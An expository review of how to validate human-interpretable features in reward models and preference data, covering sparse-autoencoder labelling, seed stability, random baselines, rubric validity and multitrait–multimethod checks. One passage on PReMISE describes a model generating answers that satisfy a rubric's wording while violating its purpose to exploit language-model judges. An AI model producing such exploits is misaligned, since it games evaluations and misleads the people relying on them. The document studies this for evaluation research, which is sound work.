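The approach comes largely from robot learning. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three paths of a simulated robot arm and asked which two were most similar. They reasoned that two paths will seem similar if they match on everything that matters to the person, such as distance from a laptop, even if the arm moves quite differently. A network turns each path into a short list of numbers. For a similar pair A and P and an odd one out N, training reduces

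max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. The loss is zero once N is farther from A than P is by at least α.

In simulation, the researchers knew the four features that determined the answers. With enough queries, a linear map recovered those features more accurately from the network trained on similarity than from networks trained on preferences. A network with random weights was often a better starting point than one trained on preferences, perhaps because preference training picks up properties that only correlate with the choices.

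Ten people, most with a technical background, then answered 100 similarity questions each. The network trained on their answers predicted the true features about twice as well as a random one. It also improved predictions of individual preferences, including the preferences of people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out. However, the researchers had told participants beforehand that the two features of interest were distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they almost "engineered" the participants' view of the task. The study is evidence that people can convey a concept through similarity judgements, but not that they would have used these concepts unprompted.

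Similarity judgements also don't solve the rotation problem. Rotating the learned features doesn't change the distances between paths, so people's answers can't determine which direction represents distance from the laptop. The researchers could find that direction because a simulator measures distance from the laptop exactly, but nobody has an exact measure of helpfulness.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to name the features. In their main task, a forager compares mushrooms that have six properties, such as colour and smell. The forager says which mushroom is better and which has the better value of each property, then lists the properties that mattered. The algorithm treats any property missing from that list as irrelevant to the choice. Suppose two mushrooms have poison and weight values of (0, 1) and (10, 2), and the forager prefers the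 first because of its poison value. The algorithm swaps the weights and adds the pair (0, 2) and (10, 1) to the data, with the first still preferred.

The same step could help separate correctness from tone. If a rater picks a confident correct answer over a hesitant wrong one and mentions only correctness, the swap adds a pair in which a hesitant correct answer beats a confident wrong one. When every pair has a swapped version, the best-fitting linear model puts no weight on tone. But raters may not notice that tone swayed them, and then the swapped pair records a choice they might not have made. Peng and colleagues also warn that such swaps may be difficult with text.

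The researchers tested the method on 36 people from Prolific, an online recruitment site, with 12 people for each type of question and 30 mushroom pairs per person. The fullest answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few properties mattered. Giving these answers did not take significantly longer than only comparing mushrooms, although a difference could easily go undetected with 12 people per group. The researchers had given participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate rewards, so accuracy here means recovering a definition that the researchers had stipulated.

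### Checking descriptions against people

Unlike the mushrooms, chatbot answers don't come with a list of properties. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract one from existing comparisons. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two embeddings. The autoencoder has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active on a typical pair. To label a feature, a language model reads five pairs on which that feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". These features describe preference data rather than the inside of a reward model, but their labels need the same kind of justification.

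Another language model then applies each description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep the description if the model's judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. This test is easy to pass because, with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. A description can therefore pass while accounting for as little as 3% of the variation in its feature. The average correlation was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation.

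Some annotators in Community Alignment, one of the seven datasets, explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues did not use these explanations to find the features. Across 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random. The feature descriptions therefore capture some of the reasons people give. However, a language model decided what counted as a match, and people are often wrong about their own reasons.

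Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted preferences. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. But "interpretable" meant that the description was clear and easy to apply, so a clear description of the wrong property would still have been rated interpretable.

Even an accurate description of a feature can mislead. In Community Alignment, stressing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators called themselves politically centrist or left-leaning. In one example, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or buying second-hand. The annotators probably disliked that advice because it was irrelevant to the request. A reward model trained on these choices could still penalise sustainability in answers to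 questions about the environment.

These checks provide little evidence about a feature labelled "correctness". The researchers removed questions with objectively right answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe each concept in words before looking for a matching feature. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into ten dimensions. In moral dilemmas, one dimension is "privacy", which runs from public exposure to keeping personal matters private. The language model compares options on each dimension, and the researchers fit a matching direction in the embeddings of a frozen text encoder. A linear model then predicts one person's choices from these ten directions.

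In two preregistered experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, with 20 choices each. In one group, the named directions predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions on dilemmas and 6.8 points better on films. Two other groups saw the model's three main inferences in words after each choice. One group could keep or delete each inference, and the other could move it to a different point on a five-level scale. The table shows what this feedback added to the named directions. The last column gives average preferences on a six-point scale, where positive numbers mean that people preferred the profile that used the feedback.

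| Task | Feedback | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the new profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or delete | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Move to another level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or delete | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Move to another level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

People preferred the new profile in all four cases. But participants who chose films and could keep or delete inferences clearly preferred it even though it predicted their choices no better. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a description matches what drives their choices. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because participants judged the profiles they saw live, and the researchers tuned the settings for accuracy afterwards.

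Better prediction doesn't show that a direction's label is correct. On films, the named directions predicted no better than the ten unnamed directions along which the embeddings varied most. To test the label "privacy", someone would have to ask people which actions are more private and compare their answers with the direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues relied on a language model for those judgments.

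### Matching features to labelled concepts

Examples that people have labelled allow a more direct test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds that people had labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, without using the labels. Then they looked for features that were active on the images with a given label.

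They score a match by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of images activating the feature that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled images that activate the feature. A search for the single best feature can miss a concept that the network has split across several features. Suppose half of the incorrect answers in a dataset contain a wrong fact, the other half contain a wrong sum, and a reward model has a separate feature for each. As a detector of incorrect answers, each feature has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Together they have an F1 of 1. A researcher who found only the first might label it "incorrect", even though it misses half of the concept. Messick would call this construct underrepresentation.

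Klotz and colleagues therefore build groups of features. They choose the feature that best matches the labelled images, set aside the images it covers, and repeat with the remaining images until F1 stops improving. A group counts as active if any of its features is active. In one autoencoder trained on the birds, five or fewer features were enough for half of the attributes. The researchers treat a group of more than ten features as a sign that the autoencoder has not learned the attribute properly. One feature can also serve several concepts. For example, "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for yellow.

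This rule works for a concept that divides into cases, such as the two kinds of error. It works less well for the example Klotz and colleagues use to motivate it, a network that represents "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A group that is active whenever either feature is active would also respond to plain bellies and striped wings.

A feature can also match a label because it detects something that often occurs with the labeled concept. For the label "sports ball", the four images that most strongly activated one matched feature were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. To catch such cases, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute at a time. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differed by one object. They then tested whether the matched features switched on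 or off as expected. With one common type of autoencoder, trained on CLIP's representations of the birds, matches to the labels kept improving until the dictionary reached 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. On the bird images, groups matched to unedited attributes also switched on or off about 21% of the time.

Mistakes in the labels limit this kind of test. One apparent mismatch for "striped breast" was an annotator's error. For "orange upperparts", the matched features were wrong, because they responded to orange on the underside of the bird. The researchers had to look at the images to tell whether the label or the feature was at fault.

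### Content validity

People who label answers as correct or incorrect need instructions, and those instructions may be incomplete. Content validity is psychologists' term for how well the parts of a measure represent the concept. The parts should all be relevant to the concept and together cover everything important in it. When people or models grade AI answers, the parts are often the criteria in a rubric, a written list of what earns or loses points.

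Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow a statistic that C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. If n members of a panel of N call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

With a panel of five, the ratio is 1 if all five call it essential, 0.6 if four do, 0.2 if three do and −0.2 if two do.

A rubric can have a high average ratio and still miss most of the concept, because the ratio covers only the criteria that the rubric contains. When Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, deleting criteria left the average ratio more or less unchanged. They therefore measure coverage separately, as

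coverage = 1 − JSD(W, A)

where W is how importance is distributed over the task's objectives and A is how the rubric distributes its points over them. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Almost any sensible criterion can sound relevant to a good answer, so the researchers also score plausible wrong criteria, including criteria from a neighbouring field and generic statements about quality. The real criteria should score clearly higher. For correctness, a useful wrong criterion would be "states its conclusions clearly and confidently". If a panel rated this as highly as "gives the right date", its approval of the other criteria would be weak evidence that they measured correctness.

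The panel in this work consists of five expert characters that GPT-5.5 invents for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task about emergency heart care. Because the characters share a model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to criteria that the panel rated less essential. This may show that the human experts weighted their criteria badly, or that the model rated the criteria wrongly.

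In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) studied language-model judges that score answers with a rubric, comparing rubrics from six sources on four preference datasets. They checked how well formed the criteria were, how consistent the scores were and how well the scores predicted human preferences. To measure how easily a bad answer could get a high score, they had one model write answers intended to satisfy a criterion's wording while violating its purpose. Another model, which did not see the judge's score, decided whether a high-scoring answer was an exploit.

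No source of rubrics was best on every measure, and agreement between judges predicted resistance to attacks poorly. Judges agreed about equally well when they used rubrics from AgentEval (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) and Inverse Constitutional AI (0.56), but attacks succeeded 33% of the time against AgentEval and 52% against Inverse Constitutional AI. A third source, Auto-Rubric, had the lowest agreement, at 0.32, and also the lowest attack success rate, at 30%. The attack success rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model identified.

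Fitting a rubric to preferences can also narrow it. Roy and colleagues kept only criteria on which the preferred answers usually scored higher. The judges' accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt fell from 58% to 34%. A criterion about tone could survive this selection if tone had swayed the raters. Because such a rubric summarises what raters preferred, it can't serve as an independent definition of correctness.

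### When people mean different things

People may also disagree about a criterion because they understand the concept differently. One person might call an answer harmful if it explains how people misuse a drug, while another might call a refusal to answer harmful because it withholds safety information. If both apply their standards consistently, no single "harmless" feature can match both people's judgments.

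Preference datasets conflict over harmful requests. Movva and colleagues found that complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and the winning answer was often unsafe.

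Despite this conflict, the two groups may mean the same thing by "harmless". The visitors may have agreed that the winning answers were harmful and wanted them anyway. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups to rate harmfulness itself and test whether equal ratings have the same meaning in each group. Even then, a rater's general impression of an answer could influence its harmfulness rating, an influence psychologists call a halo effect.

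Modelling groups separately can reveal disagreements that pooling hides. If 80% of one group prefers a refusal and 80% of an equally large group prefers the answer, the pooled preference is 50%, the same as if nobody had a preference. Movva and colleagues avoid this by estimating how much each feature's effect varies between annotators. In Community Alignment, the effect of using paragraphs instead of lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, unlike the majority. The effect of promoting cautious, authority-respecting choices varied by country, and the effect of stressing sustainability varied by country and political views.

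They then let only the effect of paragraphs vary between annotators. With 16 conversations from each person, this raised the chance that a random preferred answer ranked above a random rejected one by 1.1 percentage points. They did not personalise political features because doing so could create echo chambers.

Individual weights on a shared feature are enough when people agree on what the feature is and differ only in how much they like it. If groups mean different things by "harmless", each group needs its own feature, definition and validation study. That takes much more data, and members of one group may still disagree. A developer who releases one chatbot to everyone still has to choose between the features.

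The other option is to stipulate a definition. A developer could define "harmless" as giving no practical help with violence and validate the feature against that definition. Critics could then reject the definition without disputing the measurements, or accept it and show that the feature fails to meet it. Stipulation also allows for requirements that should not depend on a vote. Roy and colleagues do not intend their own method for objectives that should override preferences, such as minimum safety standards.

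Movva and colleagues in effect stipulated a definition of safety when they overruled some of LMArena's voters. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 comparisons that most strongly activated a feature contrasting refusals with unsafe answers. A reward model trained on the original votes chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 test, where guessing would give 25%. With those votes reversed, the model scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. RewardBench 2 has its own definition of safety, so the gain shows that the model moved towards that definition, but it doesn't show that LMArena's voters would accept it.

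Stipulating a definition is the better choice for a safety requirement, while individual weights suit matters of taste such as paragraphs and lists. But a definition settles what a label means only for people who know it. Someone who sees a feature labelled "harmless" may assume it also covers insults and bad medical advice. The label "gives no practical help with violence" is narrower, and researchers have a better chance of testing whether it is accurate.

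## Refitting and random baselines for sparse features

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two different dictionaries. The features are learned, not chosen in advance, so a label such as "ethical considerations" describes a feature from one particular run. Before testing whether that feature measures ethics, a developer can run two simpler checks: whether a second run finds the same feature, and whether a random dictionary yields labels that look just as good. Researchers have mostly run these checks on ordinary language models, although reward models built from sparse features already exist.

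### Rewards computed from sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features. They first trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, an open language model, using the final activations of about 50 million passages of web text. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as there are activations. They then discarded the model's later layers and froze the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns activations into features. Finally, they trained the earlier layers and a new reward head on comparisons between answers. The reward is

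r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is a feature's strength and each w is a learned weight. Unlike Nadaf's approximate split of a score by feature, SARM's is exact, because the reward head receives nothing except the features. But an exact split shows only how much each feature adds to the reward, and leaves open what the feature stands for. The layers beneath the frozen encoder also keep changing while the model learns from comparisons, so a feature may come to respond to different texts than it did in the original dictionary.

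The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The drop shows that the pretrained encoder helps predict preferences. Zhang and colleagues take it as confirmation that SARM uses interpretable features, but the version without the pretrained encoder still beat ArmoRM, so a high score is weak evidence that the feature labels are correct. They acknowledge that their method can't guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

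*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses dictionaries that other researchers had published for ordinary language models. For each feature, it calculates the share of preferred answers on which the feature is active minus the share of rejected answers on which it is active. It keeps the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones. To score a new answer, it computes the dot product of the answer's activations with each of these 256 features' directions and passes the results to a small network, which outputs the reward. With about 1,000 training comparisons, SparseRM predicted preferences about truthfulness better than four other reward models did.

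This selection rule picks up anything that differs between preferred and rejected answers, so a feature for confident tone may rank above one for correctness. The labels also match SparseRM's inputs only loosely, because a label describes the texts on which a feature is active. Most features are inactive on most texts, but SparseRM's input is the dot product with a feature's direction, which is almost never exactly zero.

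### How a feature gets its label

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large for people to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. For SARM, the steps were:

1. Run the reward model on a separate set of answers and record the passages on which each feature is active.
2. Put those passages, with the feature's strength on each, into a standard prompt.
3. Ask GPT-4o for a brief explanation and a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions.

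The passages used to choose a feature's label are also the evidence for that label. For the feature labelled "ethical considerations", one of the three published passages is a stock closing line that invites further questions. One sentence about reusable code is given as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Two features can be active on the same sentence, but that sentence doesn't help in deciding which label belongs to which feature.

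Other researchers also test the explanations on new passages. They give a language model the explanation and the passages, but not how strongly the feature activates on each one, and ask it to pick out those on which the feature is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each feature. The explanations scored 0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect.

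A wrong label can pass this test too. In the earlier example, tone matches correctness in 90% of answers, so the label "correct answer" would be right 90% of the time about whether a feature for confident tone is active. Randomly chosen passages contain few of the mismatched answers that would expose the mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts selected activating examples as weak evidence for a label and successful prediction on unseen passages as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, it requires difficult counterexamples and a description that separates the feature from similar ones. By this standard, the evidence for SARM's labels is weak.

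### Texts that fit the label but leave the feature inactive

A feature labelled "harmful requests" may activate only on harmful requests and still miss most of them. Examining only the examples that activate it can't reveal these misses. To test for them, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activated a feature and asked a language model to write ten more like them, without giving it a label for the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

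They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. Poor writing by the language model that wrote the new passages doesn't seem to explain the misses. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

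Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. The true averages may be lower, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that were rarely active or depended on long passages. This removed 79% of the sample in the largest dictionaries.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested paraphrases of the original text instead. In GPT-2, an older language model, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as they enlarged the dictionary and let more features be active at once. When they varied the two separately, dictionary size made little difference, but raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 cut sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, even though it improved the reconstruction. A rare feature is often only just strong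 enough to be active, so a small change in wording lets another feature replace it. SARM uses the same kind of autoencoder and allows 144 active features in its smaller version, so the test would be worth repeating there.

Huang and colleagues caution that sensitivity is "not a semantic oracle", since some features may rightly respond to exact wording. High sensitivity also doesn't prove that a feature's label is correct. If a feature's examples are all confident and correct, a language model asked for similar passages will write confident and correct ones, and a feature that tracks only tone will be active on all of them, even if it is labeled "correctness".

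### Other seeds and other dictionary sizes

A number called the seed determines the random values from which a network starts training. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds, on the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that overall similarity was greatest, once using the weights that detect features and once using the weights that reconstruct the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For Pythia 160M, 42% of the features in an autoencoder with about 33,000 were shared, compared with 30% in one with 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of features still appeared in only one run.

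Many of the features that failed to recur had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865, but the other dictionary had no similar feature. A clear label therefore does not indicate that another run would find the feature. Recurrence rates also depend on the method. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder that penalises the total strength of its active features was more stable than the newer type that SARM uses. Later work has found that the spaces spanned by groups of features recur more reliably than the individual features, which would be expected if different runs produced different rotations.

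The features that most affect a model's predictions can be less likely to recur across training runs than random features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked GPT-2's features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A few extremely large activations caused this by putting most of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can build that direction from many combinations of features, and different runs learned different combinations. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Developers who inspect a reward model will probably look first at the features that move the reward most, so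 they need recurrence rates for those features in particular.

More training data helps, but you can't tell from the usual quality measures when there is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, and scores for automated labels did not rise consistently with more data.

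The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some features improved reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there, and these could replace similar features in the smaller dictionary. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, which split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

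They explain the merging with coloured shapes. A small dictionary may have three features for colours and three for shapes, so it needs two active features to represent a blue square. A larger one may have room for a feature for each of the nine combinations, and then it needs only one active feature. Since training rewards having few active features, it favours the combinations. Correctness and tone could merge in the same way. A small dictionary might represent them separately, while a larger one might have a single feature for answers that are both correct and confident. A researcher who labelled that feature "correctness" would miss every correct answer that sounded hesitant.

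### Random dictionaries and random models

Even a feature that recurs and has a clear label might get its label from the text rather than from anything the autoencoder learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built each data point from about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders captured 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

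Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare fully trained autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, every feature's direction was set at random and kept fixed. In the second, the weights that determine which texts activate a feature were set at random and kept fixed. In the third, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

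| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute of the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines were partly trained. With fixed directions, the autoencoder could still learn when to activate each feature. In the third version, a direction's cosine similarity with its starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length. Still, if a largely random dictionary gets a label score of 0.87, a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that training has found the model's own concepts. The labels may be accurate in both cases, since a random direction can happen to respond to a describable set of texts.

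In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers, the networks behind most language models, that still had their random initial weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the label scores were similar for trained and random models in several settings. A random network has learned nothing about ethics or arithmetic, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, so a feature can respond to one particular word and receive an accurate label.

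For a reward model, a useful baseline would be the same language model before it was trained on any comparisons. Another would be a reward model trained on comparisons with the winners shuffled. If features labelled "safety" appeared just as often in either baseline, the label might still describe the texts correctly, but it would not show that the reward model had learned about safety from people's preferences.

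### Good reasoning or a finished answer

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning and then tested their own result. They used a public collection of solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They kept 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2, which they called good, and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5, which they called bad. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations these texts produced in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model. The reward determined which texts were included but was not part of the training objective.

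The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated good reasoning from bad. The score is near 1 when each item lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. With all the features, it was 0.005. The researchers then kept only the features that individually separated the two groups, projected them into a simpler space and got 0.79. This higher score is weak evidence that the autoencoder had found a small set of features for good reasoning, because the researchers chose the features for separating these 2,000 texts and then measured the separation on the same texts.

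They also looked for simpler explanations. Much of the difference between "good" and "bad" solutions was whether the solution was finished. Good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for bad ones. Among the good solutions, 99% put a final answer in a box and all of them properly closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. A classifier that used only length, the closed section and the boxed answer ranked a random good solution above a random bad one 70% of the time. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the language model, reached 83% in cross-validation and 75% on held-out texts.

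As a further control, Nagilla and colleagues ran the same texts through a published dictionary trained on ordinary text for the same model. Its silhouette score was 0.012, and none of its features separated the groups well enough to pass the selection step. Even the 50 features that differed most between the groups scored 0.02. They conclude that their score of 0.79 came from fitting the selected texts. They have not yet trained an autoencoder on similar solutions without selecting by reward, which would show whether the selection mattered or only the type of text.

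The evidence that completeness separates the groups is good but not conclusive. The three structural cues gave unstable results, with a spread of 0.20 around the average of 0.70. Removing the words linked to final answers barely weakened the word-counting classifier, so other differences in vocabulary also separated the groups, and some of those may reflect better reasoning. The experiments were also single runs. They do establish that the 0.79 can't be read as a measure of reasoning quality. Whether completeness counts as a nuisance depends on the label. It is part of "solves the problem", since an unfinished solution hasn't answered the question, but it is a nuisance if the label is meant to capture reasoning quality, since a student can reason well without finishing.

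SARM's feature for "calculations and programming" raises the same question. Two of its three published examples end in a boxed answer, and the feature has a positive weight in the reward. It may respond to calculation, to the end of a worked solution, or to both.

### Split halves and useful features

Repeating an analysis on separate parts of the data with the same dictionary takes less compute than refitting the dictionary. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to predict what a language model would learn from Dolci, a public preference dataset. They grouped related features and related comparisons, then looked for groups of features that favoured the preferred answers more strongly within one group of comparisons than elsewhere. They repeated each calculation on two separate halves of the data and kept the result only if its direction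 was the same in both.

Keeping only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the dataset removes some flukes, but a difference that is really zero will still pass about half the time. Bhalla and colleagues also ranked the results by size, which helps. The check can't show whether another dictionary would contain the same features, and anything that distorts the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers, will appear in both halves.

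The stronger evidence came from training the model on Dolci and comparing its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. Because the same features supplied both the predictions and the measurements, this result would hold even if some labels were wrong. A separate safety test checked one label. The features had suggested that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on safety after training.

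Results like this support a common defence of sparse features. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the model's true features, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing whichever size suits the task. An unstable feature can still be used to predict preferences if the predictions are tested on new data. It can also help researchers decide what to look for in a dataset. Its label may even be accurate, because a feature can respond to percentage signs whether or not a second run finds it. A developer could validate one frozen feature against fact-checkers' verdicts and use it, but would have to repeat the validation after retraining the dictionary.

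The usefulness of individual features doesn't support claims about the model as a whole. If 70% of features change with the random seed, a researcher who finds no feature for flattery can't conclude that the reward model is unaffected by flattery, since another run might have found one. For the same reason, a list of the features behind a score isn't a complete list of what influenced it. A feature's usefulness also doesn't show that its label is correct, since a feature labelled "flattery" could predict preferences while actually tracking completeness.

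### A confound can recur

A feature can be perfectly stable across refits and still be misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose every correct answer in the data sounds confident and every wrong one sounds hesitant. A single feature for both correctness and confidence then reconstructs the activations as well as two would, while keeping fewer features active. Repeated runs may all find this feature, and every language model that labels it from examples may call it "correctness".

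Delisle and Tan found real features of this kind. Five of their ten language models had one or two features that lay almost exactly along the dominant direction and recurred in every run. But the dominant direction comes from the extremely large activations, which earlier research had found to be mostly independent of what the text says. The most reproducible features in these dictionaries may therefore carry very little information about the text.

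Paulo and Belrose found that the features shared by all nine of their runs tended to be those active most often. In a reward model, these could easily include length, formatting and a confident tone, which appear in far more answers than any particular kind of error. A researcher who kept only recurring features might therefore keep a common feature for tone and discard a rare one for false citations, and training with more seeds would not correct this.

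## Studies that correlate features with other measures

A feature labelled "correctness" may appear in every training run but measure something else, such as politeness. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this kind of mistake by measuring several attributes, each by several methods, and examining all the correlations together.

### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

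Campbell and Fiske called their table of correlations a multitrait–multimethod matrix. A trait is the attribute that a measure is supposed to capture. Measuring each of three traits by three methods gives nine measures and 36 correlations between them. Nine of these correlations are between measures of the same trait by different methods, and psychologists call them validity coefficients. Another nine are between measures of different traits by the same method, and the remaining 18 are between measures that differ in both trait and method.

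The diagonal of the table holds each measure's reliability. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* is a 2025 study that uses the matrix to check ergonomic assessments of factory work. It expects the reliabilities to be the highest numbers in the table, since a measure should agree with itself better than with anything else. Campbell and Fiske set four tests for the other entries:

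- Each validity coefficient should be clearly above zero and reasonably large.
- It should be higher than the correlations of its two measures with different traits measured by the other method.
- It should also be higher than the correlations of its two measures with different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The comparison with scores from the same method is usually the hardest test to pass, because those scores can agree for reasons unrelated to the traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three tests to language models that play people with given personalities. Of 360 validity coefficients, 99% were significantly above zero, so nearly all would have passed a check of only whether the methods agreed. But only 71% exceeded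 the correlations within a method, and 68% passed all three tests.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) proposed using the matrix for scores of machine-written text, with different raters as the methods. Researchers can use the matrix in the same way for reward features.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to validate three features of a reward model, labelled correctness (C), politeness (P) and brevity (B). A panel of people rates the same answers for each attribute. Automatic checks compare each answer with a reference solution, count polite phrases and count words. All the numbers in this example are invented, and they come from one formula:

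score = t × attribute + m × method + noise

In this model, t is how strongly a score depends on the attribute it is meant to measure, and m is how strongly it depends on the method effect, which is shared by all scores from the same method. Scores, attributes and method effects all have a variance of 1. In these answers, correctness correlates with politeness at 0.2 and with brevity at 0.1. Politeness and brevity correlate at −0.3 because polite answers tend to be longer.

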